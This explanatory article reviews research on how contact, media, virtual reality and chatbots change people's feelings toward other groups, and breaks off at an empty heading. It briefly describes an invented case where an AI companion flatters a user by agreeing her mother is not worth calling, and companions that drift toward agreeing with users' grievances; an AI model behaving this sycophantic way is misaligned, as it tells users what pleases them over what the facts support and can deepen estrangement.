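# AI companions and how their users feel about other people

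## How contact changes feelings toward other people, and where AI companions come in

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses for ongoing emotional company, whether it is an app sold for that purpose or a general assistant. Users talk to these systems about their relatives, friends, colleagues and political opponents, and these conversations can leave them feeling warmer or colder toward the people they discuss.

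Talking to an AI can change how people feel about others in different ways. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested whether American Democrats would feel warmer toward Republicans after talking for ten minutes to a chatbot that answered as a Republican would. In an invented but ordinary case, a woman argues with her mother and tells her AI companion about it that evening, and the companion agrees that her mother is not worth calling.

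In the first case somebody set out to change how people felt, while the daughter's cooler feelings in the second are an unintended side effect, perhaps of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. The first case also involves feelings about millions of strangers who vote a certain way, and the second involves feelings about one particular person. Other combinations are possible. A developer could build a chatbot to help estranged siblings make up, and a companion could feed a user's dislike of a whole ethnic group without anyone intending it.

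A social attitude is how a person feels about, judges and is inclined to treat other people or groups. Prejudice is a negative social attitude toward people because of the group they belong to. (The daughter may be unfair to her mother, but she isn't prejudiced against her.) Empathy can mean sharing another person's feelings, which psychologists call emotional empathy, or understanding their point of view, which they call cognitive empathy, and a person can have one without the other.

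In most experiments on AI and social attitudes, as in the one with the Republican chatbot, people chat briefly with a bot that researchers built for the study. Using a companion for months is different, and there is much less evidence about it. The theory behind the experiments is also mostly about groups, and it predates AI companions by decades.

### The contact hypothesis

The psychologist Gordon Allport gave the theory its best-known form in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). His contact hypothesis holds that meeting members of an outgroup under good conditions reduces prejudice against that group. An ingroup is a group that a person identifies with, and an outgroup is a parallel group that they see as other. In *Indirect and Mediated Intergroup Contact*, Harwood (2017) uses these terms only for large groups such as nationalities and religions, not small ones like work teams.

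Allport drew on studies of desegregation. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) describes one that compared two housing projects in Newark, which put Black and white residents in separate buildings, with two similar projects in New York City, which assigned apartments without regard to race. White women in the mixed projects had more positive contact with their Black neighbors, thought more highly of them, and were more supportive of interracial housing.

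Allport did not think that just any meeting would do. He named four conditions:

- The groups have equal status within the situation, whatever their status outside it.
- They have common goals.
- They cooperate to reach those goals.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

Army barracks come about as close as real life gets to the ideal conditions for contact between groups. Privates hold the same rank, share goals, and depend on one another to do the work, and officers enforce all of this. In a Norwegian experiment, Finseraas and Kotsadam randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, some with soldiers from ethnic minorities. The results were modest, according to the summary in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025). Living with minority soldiers improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic but did not change their view of whether immigrants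 make Norway a better place to live.

### How researchers measure warmth

Researchers often compare results like these using the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate their warmth toward a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Democrats who had talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans 29.2 on average, compared with 17.0 among Democrats who had chatted with a different bot about cats and dogs.

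Is a gap of 12.2 points large? That depends on how much individuals differ from one another anyway. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). The spread here was about 21 points, so

d = (29.2 − 17.0) / 21 ≈ 0.58.

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so this is a respectable effect. The raw score is still cold, though, at 29 out of 100.

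Thermometer ratings can mislead in two ways. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a polite Republican chatbot can probably guess what the researchers are hoping for and may answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The second problem concerns affective polarization, the gap between warmth toward one's own political side and warmth toward the other. This gap can shrink without anyone coming to like their opponents more. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that appeared to belong to their own party but disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. Their polarization fell, mainly because they felt less warm toward their own side.

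### Does contact work?

The case for contact rests mainly on Pettigrew and Tropp's 2006 meta-analysis, which pooled 515 studies with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. They found an average correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, so people with more contact tended to be somewhat less prejudiced. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in prejudice goes along with variation in contact. The equivalent d is roughly 0.43. More contact went with less prejudice in 94% of the samples, and the average correlation was nearly identical for racial or ethnic groups and for other groups, such as the elderly or people with disabilities.

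A correlation can't show which way the influence runs, because tolerant people may simply seek out contact. Only 5% of the studies were true experiments, in which participants are randomly assigned to have contact or not. Pettigrew and Tropp therefore checked whether the link was weaker where participants had no choice about meeting the outgroup. It was a little stronger, at −0.28, and in the experiments it reached −0.34, which is decent evidence that contact has some effect. They also looked for publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often than others. Most of their tests found little sign of it. One found a lot, and correcting for the missing studies reduced the overall relationship to about zero, though a smaller link remained in the studies with strong control groups.

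Thirteen years later, Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, used stricter criteria, keeping only studies that assigned face-to-face contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day after the contact began. Out of hundreds of studies, 27 qualified. Of 27 comparisons, 24 favored contact, and the average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, which is consistent with the older result. But larger studies tended to find smaller effects, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. When they projected the trend to an infinitely large study, the effect disappeared, though with a very wide margin of error. The three studies with a pre-analysis plan, meaning that the researchers had committed to their analysis in advance, had an average effect of 0.016, compared with 0.45 for the rest.

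There were only three studies, and their differences went beyond paperwork. The review also included no experiments on racial or ethnic contact with anyone over 25, and effects were much larger for prejudice against people with disabilities than for racial, ethnic or religious prejudice.

Pettigrew and Tropp found that more rigorous studies showed larger effects, while Paluck, Green and Green found that the most rigorous studies showed almost no effect. I think the two reviews seem to contradict each other mostly because they use "rigorous" to mean different things.

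Pettigrew and Tropp scored studies higher for features such as reliable questionnaires and control groups with no earlier contact. A researcher could have both and still measure ten outcomes and write up only the best one, though a public plan makes that much harder.

Lowe's review has since tested this on a larger scale, with 41 experiments that researchers had registered in advance and nearly 40,000 participants. The average effect of contact was 0.08 standard deviations, about enough to raise the share of people answering yes to a question from 50% to 54%. Contact improved people's feelings and behavior toward the individuals they had met more than toward the outgroup as a whole. Lowe estimates that around a quarter of future contact programs would make things slightly worse. So contact probably helps on average, but far less than the older figures suggest.

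The evidence for Allport's conditions is weak, or at least unclear. Allport warned that casual contact without them would mean "the more contact the more trouble." Pettigrew and Tropp found that programs designed around the conditions worked better (−0.29 against −0.20), but contact without them was still associated with lower prejudice. In Lowe's data, in-person experiments that met all four conditions did no better than the rest. However, the few experiments that deliberately varied a condition tend to show that it helps. In one from Mexico, people worked on a short task with a supporter of a rival party, and the improvement lasted only when both partners' answers counted equally.

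### Three routes from contact to feeling

Researchers have concentrated on three ways that contact might reduce prejudice. People may learn about the outgroup and drop false beliefs, become less anxious about dealing with its members, or come to empathize with them.

In *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, Pettigrew and Tropp (2008) compared three routes by which contact might reduce prejudice: more knowledge about the outgroup, lower anxiety and greater empathy. Each route needs two links. For knowledge, people with more contact have to know more about the outgroup, and people who know more have to be less prejudiced than others with the same amount of contact. Multiplying the strengths of the two links gives the part of the effect that the route explains. For knowledge, the links were 0.22 and −0.08, which multiply to about −0.018, or roughly 6% of the total correlation of −0.30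 in those samples. The same calculation gives about 31% for lower anxiety and 30% for empathy.

So knowing more about a group seems to matter much less than being at ease with its members or empathizing with them. But the figures come from different sets of studies, only 14 samples measured empathy, and the analysis can't establish cause. Perhaps people who were less prejudiced to begin with were also less anxious. Harwood (2010) also suggests in *The Contact Space* that knowledge may look weak because researchers have mostly measured feelings. Learning might have mattered more if they had measured beliefs more often. The distinction between knowledge and feeling matters for chatbots, which can easily supply information but have no feelings for a user to share.

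### From a person to a chatbot

Many people rarely meet members of the outgroup in question, or avoid them when they can, so psychologists have tried substitutes for face-to-face contact. *Beyond direct contact* (2020) reviews several of these. They can be ordered by how much of the other person is missing compared with a face-to-face meeting.

Electronic contact is live contact over the internet between members of different groups. Typically, people from two groups work together on a task by text chat. Researchers have tried this with Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, among others. Participants can't see or hear each other, but they are still dealing with a real person who can answer, take offense or become a friend. The lack of faces and voices may not make contact less effective. In Lowe's review, online contact had larger effects than in-person contact, by about 0.25 standard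 deviations. But only seven experiments were online, nearly all of them about political parties, and possible explanations for the larger effects include both lower anxiety and stronger demand effects.

The next step down is mediated contact, which reaches people through television, radio or film. It becomes parasocial contact when the audience feels a one-sided bond with a person or character who does not know them. Harwood ranks television above e-mail in richness because viewers can see a face and hear a voice. Television is lower on this ladder, which ranks contact by how much another person takes part in the exchange. A television character can't respond to the viewer, and somebody else has written the lines. But the viewer also has little reason to fear making a bad impression.

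Synthetic contact is conversation with an AI that represents a member of an outgroup. The user gets replies, but there is no person on the other side who can change their mind about the user or meet them later, and the picture of the group is only as accurate as the model's output. Pettigrew and Tropp defined contact as face-to-face interaction between members of different groups, so their result of −0.21 is weak evidence about this case. It is also unclear what equal status with a chatbot would be. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that the absence of a person may be an advantage, since the user doesn't risk being judged. That could lower anxiety during the chat, but feeling relaxed with a bot doesn't mean the user will feel relaxed with a real member of the group.

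Most AI companions don't even represent the other person. The daughter's companion comments on her mother rather than standing in for her. The closest parallel in contact research is extended contact, in which people's attitudes toward an outgroup improve when they learn that a friend has friends in it. One explanation is that the friend's example shows them what people like themselves approve of. A companion that a user treats as a friend might have a similar influence, for better or worse. It might ask what the mother was worried about, which would at least invite cognitive empathy. If it agrees that her mother isn't worth calling, the daughter has one more reason to avoid the conversation in which she could learn what the worry was.

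## Television, radio, sport and virtual reality

People grew attached to newsreaders and soap-opera characters decades before they could talk to a chatbot. In 1956 Horton and Wohl named this para-social interaction, and observed that radio, television and film give audiences "the illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer." In *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis*, Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes (2005) combined this idea with Allport's and proposed that getting to know a member of an outgroup on screen can reduce prejudice against the whole group, much as meeting one in person can.

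### Why a one-sided bond might work

Schiappa and colleagues treat prejudice as a hasty generalization about a category of people. Suppose a viewer has a vague and unfavorable idea of gay men, and over a few weeks gets to know and like a gay character in a drama. The viewer now likes one gay man but dislikes gay men in general, which is uncomfortable. One way to remove the discomfort is to think better of gay men.

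Viewers can also decide that the character is an exception. The hypothesis therefore has conditions. Viewers should repeatedly see several members of the group who differ from one another, and these characters should be likable and easy to identify as members. It omits most of Allport's own conditions, since it is hard to say what equal status between a viewer and a sitcom character would mean.

Schiappa and colleagues cite research in which viewers described television personalities and friends in similar ways, and reacted to the imagined loss of a favorite character much as they would to a breakup. Viewers know that a character is fictional, but most of the time they don't make the effort to keep it in mind.

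If contact through a screen works like contact in person, it should have the most effect on people who have little contact in person. A survey by the same researchers about the sitcom *Will & Grace* fits this prediction. Students who watched it more often were less prejudiced against gay men. The link between involvement with the characters and lower prejudice was strongest among students with few or no gay acquaintances, and not significant among those with three or more gay friends. However, students who dislike gay men are unlikely to watch the show often, so the survey can't show that watching it reduced prejudice.

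### Three studies with students

Schiappa and colleagues then ran three studies in which they controlled what people watched. One took place in a university course on *Six Feet Under*, a drama about a family who run a funeral home. David, one of the sons, is gay and at first hides it from his family, while his partner Keith is an openly gay police officer. Over five weeks, the 174 students watched ten episodes in class, with no discussion. A short questionnaire measured their prejudice against gay men, with higher scores meaning less prejudice. Among students who had never seen the show, the average score rose from 19.1 at the start of the course to 21.4 after the last episode, a d of about 0.4. Attitudes toward lesbians hardly changed.

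The study had no control group, so something else that happened during those five weeks might explain the change. The students had also signed up for a course about this show. Liking the characters is supposed to drive the process, but the results for it were mixed. Students who found Keith likable tended to be less prejudiced afterwards, but there was no significant link for David, even though his coming out was one of the main storylines.

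The researchers designed the next study much better. They randomly assigned 160 students either to a control group or to watch three episodes of *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy*, a reality show in which five gay men make over a straight man's home, clothes and habits. Only half of the students answered the prejudice questionnaire beforehand, at least two weeks earlier, in case answering it changed how people watched the show. Among those who had not answered it beforehand, viewers scored 55.9 on a longer version of the scale and the control group scored 48.7, a d of about 0.5. Among those who had, viewers' scores rose from 50.2 to 55.5, while the control group's did not change significantly. The gain was larger among viewers with no close gay friends or colleagues than among other viewers (6.6 points against 4.1), as the hypothesis predicts, though this difference was only just significant.

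In the last study, 61 students either watched *Dress to Kill*, a stand-up show that the comedian Eddie Izzard performed in women's clothes, or heard a lecture on public speaking. Viewers' attitudes toward male transvestites (the term used in both the show and the study) became more favorable, with scores rising from 41.5 to 47.5, while the lecture group's scores stayed at about 43. Viewers who liked Izzard more had more favorable attitudes after the show, but their attitudes had not improved significantly more than those of other viewers. Perhaps students who were already tolerant liked Izzard more.

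In both experiments the students answered as soon as the show ended. Students who had just watched more than two hours of *Queer Eye* could guess why they were being asked about gay men, and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect). The *Queer Eye* viewers' attitudes toward lesbians did not change, which is weak evidence against this, because a student who only wanted to look tolerant would probably have given kinder answers about lesbians too. Schiappa and colleagues did not follow up with the students, and they left open whether the changes would last.

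Random assignment solves the problem of viewers choosing what they watch only in the laboratory. At home, the most prejudiced people, whose attitudes have the most room to improve, can change the channel. The experiments therefore estimate a show's effect on people who sit through it rather than its effect on a whole country.

### Portrayals that make prejudice worse

Banas, Bessarabova and Massey (2020), in *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice*, pooled 79 cases with 21,857 participants. Positive mediated contact was associated with lower prejudice (average correlation −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.17). This is about as strong as the −0.21 that Pettigrew and Tropp found for meetings in person. Negative mediated contact, such as watching hostile or frightening portrayals of a group, was associated with higher prejudice (+0.31, 0.24 to 0.38). The correlations for positive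 and negative mediated contact are equivalent to d values of roughly 0.47 and 0.65 in magnitude.

Contact through media can therefore raise prejudice as well as lower it, so it shouldn't be assumed to help. The effect was larger for bad portrayals (0.31) than for good ones (0.23), but the difference was not statistically significant, so the result doesn't establish that bad portrayals are more powerful.

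Anxiety about dealing with the outgroup and empathy for it helped to explain the effects, as they do for contact in person. The effects did not differ significantly between parasocial contact with an outgroup character and vicarious contact, in which viewers watch a member of their own group interact with someone from the outgroup. Length of exposure also made no significant difference. This last result is a reason not to assume that months with an AI companion will do far more than a ten-minute chat, although few media experiments resemble months of daily conversation.

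Experiments produced stronger effects than surveys. One possible reason is that experimenters often measure attitudes right after the program, when people remember it best and can most easily guess the study's purpose. The effects of in-person contact looked much weaker in Lowe's preregistered experiments, and there is no obvious reason why the effects in media studies would hold up better.

A later experiment also suggests that familiarity does not always lead to warmth. In *Tidying Up Attitudes, Queer Eye Style*, 241 people watched either the 2018 version of *Queer Eye* or *Tidying Up With Marie Kondo*. The researchers tested which reactions to the people on screen might link the programs to attitudes toward gay men or Asian women. Liking was the only reaction that did so for attitudes toward gay men, while both liking and respect for competence were linked to less negative attitudes toward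 Asian women. But a third reaction, the feeling of knowing someone well enough to predict what they will do, was linked to increases in both positive and negative attitudes toward Asian women. Getting to know someone on screen may give viewers more reasons both to like and to dislike a group.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

Rwanda was a much harder test than students watching television in a classroom. In 1994 a genocide killed about three-quarters of the country's Tutsi minority in three months. The radio station RTLM had added more and more anti-Tutsi jokes and commentary to its talk shows, and an international tribunal later convicted its founders of crimes of genocide.

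Ten years after the genocide, the nongovernmental organization LaBenevolencija used radio for the opposite purpose. Its soap opera *Musekeweya* (*New Dawn*) follows two fictional communities that fall into violence after a land shortage and government favoritism. Censors would have removed any mention of Hutus and Tutsis, but the parallel was clear. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace, against the wishes of leaders who want war.

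Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the drama *Musekeweya* with 480 adults in 12 communities. Paluck matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to hear it, while the other heard a soap opera about health and AIDS. Every month for a year, research assistants visited each community, played four 20-minute episodes to the group and provided drinks. Both sets of listeners got the visits, company and entertainment, so only the story differed.

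The drama mostly didn't change listeners' personal beliefs. They were no more likely than the health group to agree that violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were less likely to believe that traumatized people can recover, the reverse of the program's message. Paluck suggests that people resist a lesson about something they have lived through. The scriptwriters wanted to teach that mass violence doesn't come suddenly, but one participant remembered it falling "like a sudden rain."

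Perceptions of social norms, meaning what people do or ought to do, changed more, most clearly on marriage between groups. Listeners to *Musekeweya* were no more convinced that such marriages bring peace, but they were less likely to say that they tell, or would tell, their children to marry within their own group. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of giving this advice, the drama lowered that chance to roughly 40%. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about traumatic experiences. They expressed slightly more empathy for prisoners, genocide survivors, poor people and political leaders (3.52 against 3.41 on a four-point scale).

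At the end of the year, each community received a portable stereo and a set of cassettes at a goodbye party and had to decide how to share them. Participants thought the study was over, but two researchers sat at the back and took notes. In the health groups, somebody would usually suggest giving the stereo to the local authority, and everyone would agree. In the *Musekeweya* groups, people were more likely to object, for example by proposing that the group look after it together. Across the six pairs, Paluck counted seven dissenting opinions in the *Musekeweya* groups and one in the health groups.

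Those numbers are small, but it is hard to explain them as people telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. The contrast between beliefs and norms is less reliable because it depends partly on how Paluck sorted the questions. For instance, she counted the statement that it is naive to trust people as a norm, though it could easily be seen as a personal belief.

Paluck also suspects that listening in a group mattered. A listener who hears the neighbors cheer when a character defies a warmongering leader learns what the neighbors think as well as what the scriptwriters think. But nobody in the experiment listened alone, so it could not test this idea.

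### Mohamed Salah in Liverpool

LaBenevolencija set out to change people, whereas Liverpool F.C. signed the Egyptian forward Mohamed Salah in June 2017 simply to win soccer matches. Salah is openly Muslim and bows to the ground in prayer after scoring, which he did often the following season. Liverpool's fans thus had repeated contact, on screen or from the stands, with a likable and easily identifiable member of an outgroup. *Can Exposure to Celebrities Reduce Prejudice?* (Alrababa'h, Marble and colleagues, 2021) examined whether this affected hate crimes and what fans wrote on Twitter.

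The hate crime analysis compares the actual rate in Merseyside, the police area that includes Liverpool, with an estimate of what it would have been if Salah had gone elsewhere. The estimate comes from a version of the synthetic control method, in which a statistical model finds patterns in other police areas that matched Merseyside's record before the signing, then uses those areas to project its record afterwards. The actual hate crime rate was 16% below the projection, averaged over the months from the signing to April 2018.

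To see whether this could be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for 23 other police areas, as if Salah had moved there instead. None had a larger fall than Merseyside, but one had a rise larger than Merseyside's fall. Counting Merseyside, 2 of the 24 areas had a change at least this large in either direction, so the p-value is 0.083. That is suggestive but misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. Counting only falls, the p-value is 1 in 24, or 0.042. None of 14 other types of crime in Merseyside fell by as much, so a general drop in crime doesn't explain the result.

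The size of the effect is a little hard to believe. Only about 39% of the hate crimes targeted Muslims. If Salah's arrival reduced only anti-Muslim crimes, those would have had to fall by about 40% to bring the total down by 16%. If other hate crimes fell too, then something broader than warmer feelings toward Muslims was involved.

The Twitter analysis covered about 15 million tweets by 60,000 British followers of six clubs. Some 44,000 of the tweets mentioned Muslims or Islam, and the researchers trained software on hand-labeled examples to identify which of these were hostile. After Salah joined, 3.8% of Liverpool fans' tweets about Muslims were anti-Muslim, compared with a projected 7.3%. But this share can fall because fans write more friendly tweets about Muslims, which would be a welcome change, even if hostile fans write as many as before. Liverpool fans had a new reason to write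 friendly tweets, since they were singing about wanting to sit in a mosque.

Alrababa’h and colleagues also looked at Salah's teammate Sadio Mané, a Senegalese Muslim who had joined a year earlier and received less press coverage. They found a similar effect on tweets but none on hate crimes. They attribute the difference to devoted fans knowing about Mané's religion while the wider public did not.

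They then surveyed 8,060 Liverpool fans, and showed some of them a picture of Salah praying and a short text about his faith. In the group that saw neither, 18% thought Islam was compatible with British values. Seeing the picture and text raised this by about 5 percentage points. It had no significant effect on whether fans felt they had much in common with British Muslims, and opinions of immigrants did not change. These fans already knew Salah, so the survey measures the effect of drawing attention to his religion rather than the effect of watching him.

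Fans' affection for a player may also depend on results. Mesut Özil, a German player of Turkish descent, complained, "I am a German when we win and an immigrant when we lose." The UCLA Initiative to Study Hate's *Beyond Salah* describes a larger study that the same researchers planned, covering thousands of players in seven European countries. Among other things, they want to learn whether hostility to Muslims returns when Muslim players stop scoring.

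### Virtual reality and empathy

A virtual reality headset surrounds the user with a computer-generated scene that responds to their movements. The user can take the place of a member of an outgroup instead of watching them, so enthusiasts have called the technology the "ultimate empathy machine."

In *Building long-term empathy*, Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned people to spend about 15 minutes on a story about becoming homeless. Some experienced it in a virtual reality headset, while others used a cheaper method, reading the story and imagining that it was happening to them. The main character loses a job and an apartment, sleeps in a car until the police impound it, and ends up riding a bus at night for warmth. The analysis included 117 people, who also answered surveys two, four and eight weeks later.

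Right after the experience, both groups reported about the same support for a housing measure. But 82% of the headset group signed a petition for it, compared with 61% of the readers, although the researchers had reminded everyone that the measure would raise their taxes. The two groups offered similar amounts of money to a homeless shelter. Attitudes toward homeless people started out similar and declined in both groups over eight weeks, more slowly in the headset group (from 6.56 to 6.35 on a nine-point scale) than among the readers (from 6.39 to 6.07).

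In one of the longer follow-ups in the field, Herrera and colleagues found that attitudes toward homeless people stayed more favorable in one exercise group than in the other. This can't show that either exercise improved anyone's attitudes, because they did not measure attitudes beforehand or include a group that skipped both exercises.

A second experiment with 439 people added two more groups. One used the virtual environment on an ordinary computer screen, and the other read only facts and statistics about homelessness.

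| What people did | Empathy (1 to 7) | Signed the petition |
|---|---|---|
| Read facts and statistics | 4.79 | 75% |
| Read the story and imagined it | 5.31 | 63% |
| Used a computer screen | 5.21 | 66% |
| Used a headset | 5.16 | 85% |

The people who read the facts felt the least empathy, yet more of them signed than of those who read the story. The difference in signatures between the facts and the headset was not statistically significant. So empathy can't be the whole reason people signed. Headset users also rated homeless people as slightly less "evolved," on a scale from ape to human, than computer-screen users did. This difference was borderline, but the researchers point out that one of the bus passengers harasses the user, which is more unpleasant in a headset. A scene meant to create sympathy may therefore have worked partly as negative contact.

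*Virtual Reality Increases Empathy but Not Donations Towards Child Refugees* (Martingano, Henritze and colleagues, 2020) reports a preregistered trial in which virtual reality produced a lasting increase in self-reported empathy, but people gave no more money.

*Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy* (Martingano, Hererra and Konrath, 2021) combined 43 studies of virtual reality with 5,644 participants. On average, the experiences made users feel more for other people but did not make them better at seeing things from another person's point of view, or more inclined to try. The researchers suggest that a vivid scene can arouse feelings automatically, while understanding someone else's perspective takes effort, and a headset shows users much of what they would otherwise have to imagine. Virtual reality was also no better at raising empathy than reading about people and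 imagining their experiences, and the more immersive and interactive systems did no better than cardboard headsets.

Ventura, Badenes-Ribera and colleagues (2020) had found nearly the reverse. In their meta-analysis, virtual reality improved perspective-taking (d = 0.51) but had no clear effect on empathy (d = 0.21). However, they had only nine samples, and the confidence interval for empathy ran from −0.37 to 0.79, so a substantial benefit is still possible. The two analyses clearly conflict only on cognitive empathy, where the larger one deserves more weight.

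The answer may depend partly on whose perspective people take. In *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* (van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018), 180 participants played games for real stakes with a supposed partner. Those who had first experienced a day in the partner's life in virtual reality became more inclined to consider the partner's point of view, but those who had experienced a different person's day did not. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reduce prejudice against a whole group. It would matter less for the woman who has quarreled with her mother, because she only needs to understand one person.

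### What a companion adds

Unlike a television character, a companion replies to the user, can remember earlier conversations and adapts to what the user tells it. Viewers who think David Fisher is unlike other gay men can't raise this with him, but a user can tell a chatbot why they distrust a group and get an answer to that objection. If cognitive empathy takes effort, a companion that asks for the mother's side of the quarrel might also do more than a moving scene, though none of the studies of television or virtual reality tested anything like this.

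A companion's memory makes the bond less one-sided than a viewer's bond with a character on a screen. A companion that accurately recalls last month's argument can make the user feel known in a way that a newsreader can't. But a viewer who grows fond of Keith has grown fond of a gay man, whereas most companions don't represent the people their users talk about. A talk-radio host might be a closer comparison, because listeners also form one-sided bonds with hosts, who can make them think better or worse of other people.

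Adaptation also changes the problem of self-selection. A prejudiced viewer has to find a hostile program, but a user who complains about the same people every night can turn a fairly neutral companion into one that agrees. Paluck's listeners all heard the same episodes, whatever they thought of them, and listened with their neighbors. Conversations with a companion are usually private, so if Paluck is right about the value of listening together, even a well-designed companion would lack part of what made the radio drama work.

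## Chatbots between ethnic and national groups

Electronic contact, unlike radio and television, connects people with a real member of the other group who can answer them. It also gives people time to think before each reply. Anonymity may help by making people worry less about what strangers think of them, but it can also make them more hostile.

*Allport meets internet* (Imperato, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) pooled 23 studies of online contact with 6,576 participants. The average effect favored contact (d = 0.36). It was 0.46 in surveys, where people had chosen whom to talk to, and 0.29 in experiments. Some of the survey figure probably reflects tolerant people seeking out contact, so 0.29 is the better estimate of the effect of online contact. That is still much higher than the 0.08 that Lowe found in preregistered experiments on contact of all kinds. Imperato and colleagues found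 no statistical sign of publication bias, but they had only three unpublished studies, all from one research group.

Results varied widely, and Allport's conditions explained only a little of the variation. Experiments in which participants were told to cooperate had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.15 for the others. Common goals, support from an authority, and holding several sessions instead of one each made no significant difference.

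*Does Digital Intergroup Contact Reduce Prejudice?* (Pereira da Costa, Bierwiaczonek and Bianchi, 2024) combined 88 samples totaling 9,385 people and found a somewhat smaller effect, 0.25. Communicating with people by computer had larger effects than other digital activities, such as meeting computer-controlled characters. Chatbots are computer-controlled too, so they may also have smaller effects than contact with people. But they can respond to whatever the user writes, while game characters have traditionally had only a few scripted lines.

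### A facilitator in Afghanistan

The least intrusive way to add an AI is to have it run a discussion in which people still talk to each other. An experiment published in 2024 tried this in Afghanistan in May and June 2022, less than a year after the Taliban, who are mostly Pashtun, returned to power and ethnic tensions rose sharply.

The researchers recruited 64 Pashtuns, 32 Tajiks and 32 Hazaras, and divided them into 32 discussion groups, each with two Pashtuns and either two Tajiks or two Hazaras. The participants used an online platform that showed everyone's ethnicity but not their names. Each group spent two hours writing a proposal about Afghanistan's frozen assets, and then three days drafting a policy on informal settlements, with members logging in whenever it suited them.

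Eight groups talked among themselves. In the other 24, a program with the profile name "AI facilitator" joined in. It was much simpler than today's chatbots. It sorted each post into an issue, an idea, or an argument for or against an idea, and then posted a suitable prompt, such as a question about the merits of an idea. Eight groups used each of its three versions. One version responded to every kind of post, one encouraged people to raise issues, and one asked them for ideas.

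Participants answered questions before the discussions, after the first one and after the second. To measure prejudice, the researchers asked participants how close a relationship they would accept with a member of the other group, on a scale from marriage (1) through neighbor (3) to exclusion from the country (7). They also asked how anxious participants would feel if they were the only member of their group in a discussion.

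With the facilitator, anxiety fell after the first discussion (d = 0.37) and stayed lower after the second. Prejudice had also fallen slightly by the end (d = 0.22). Without the facilitator, anxiety did not change and prejudice rose a little, though the rise was not statistically significant. The three versions of the facilitator had similar results. People in the facilitated groups also contributed more ideas, an average of 26 each compared with 20.

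These are encouraging results from a very hard setting, but there are several reasons for caution. Only 32 people, in eight groups, went without the facilitator. The analysis treated participants as independent, although four people who spend days in the same discussion affect each other, and one bad-tempered group could have shifted the average. The facilitated and unfacilitated participants also differed somewhat in prejudice before they started (d = 0.33, just short of significance), which makes the later changes harder to interpret. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, because they weren't sure they could carry out the study at all under the Taliban.

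It is also unclear how much the AI mattered, since no group had a human facilitator. The researchers suggest that the program acted as a kind of authority supporting the contact. A simpler explanation is that its questions kept people working together, which would fit Imperato and colleagues' data, where cooperation made a difference but authority didn't. The program can't have helped by responding to prejudiced remarks, because it couldn't recognize them.

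### Products as members of an outgroup

Hermann, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025), in *Reducing prejudice with counter‐stereotypical AI*, observe that current AI systems often reinforce prejudices or avoid the subject. They propose that companies instead make AI products that act as "proxy" members of an outgroup and contradict the stereotypes about it. They expect that interacting with these products instead of people from the outgroup would allow "more repeated, direct, unavoidable, private, non‐judgmental, collaborative, and need‐satisfying contact."

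In a hypothetical example, a man who thinks women are hopeless with tools might have a home-repair assistant with a woman's name and voice. He consults it whenever a pipe leaks, so the contact is repeated and meets a need. He asks in private, so nobody thinks less of him for not knowing where the valve is. If he can't change the voice, he also can't avoid the contact, whereas prejudiced viewers can change the channel. This raises the question of whether he consented to the contact.

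The man could still decide that the app is good at plumbing without changing his opinion of women. Television viewers can treat a likable character as an exception, and software is even easier to dismiss because it isn't a member of the group.

Some early evidence suggests that AI can briefly weaken a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) gave 782 people a first-impressions task with character recommendations generated by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Recommendations that followed gender stereotypes made people's judgments more stereotyped. Recommendations that went against them eliminated the bias and even reversed it, but this influence spread less well. *Computers Are Soci(Et)Al Actors* (Voronin, 2026) reports preliminary results in which AI agents whose profiles identified them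 as transgender reduced people's anxiety and increased their empathy toward transgender people, compared with agents whose profiles did not.

In a master's thesis, *Can AI-Mediated Intergroup Contact Improve Intergroup Attitudes?*, Wu (2026) tested more directly whether a chatbot can stand in for a member of a national group. The analysis included 76 European Canadian students, who chatted for 15 minutes with either a chatbot that presented itself as a Chinese international student or one with no ethnic identity. In both conditions, the conversation followed prompts designed to build friendship.

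Students who had talked to the "Chinese student" felt warmer toward Chinese international students afterwards than before, but not significantly warmer than students who had talked to the other bot (p = 0.78). The Chinese-identified chatbot was better liked as a conversation partner, and the evidence that it made students more interested in Chinese culture was mixed. So people can enjoy talking to a bot that represents a group without the conversation making them much warmer toward the group.

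A study of this size could easily miss a small effect, but the result is far from the d of 0.58 for Democrats who talked to the Republican chatbot. One possible reason is that the Democrats' feelings started out so cold that they had plenty of room to improve.

*AI-driven digital humans for E-contact* (Manfredi, Puzella and colleagues, 2025) is a registered plan for a study that has no results yet. Seventy white university students will talk daily for three days to an animated AI assistant that appears either Black or white. They will first get acquainted with the assistant and later cooperate with it on a task.

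### An envoy with something to pass on

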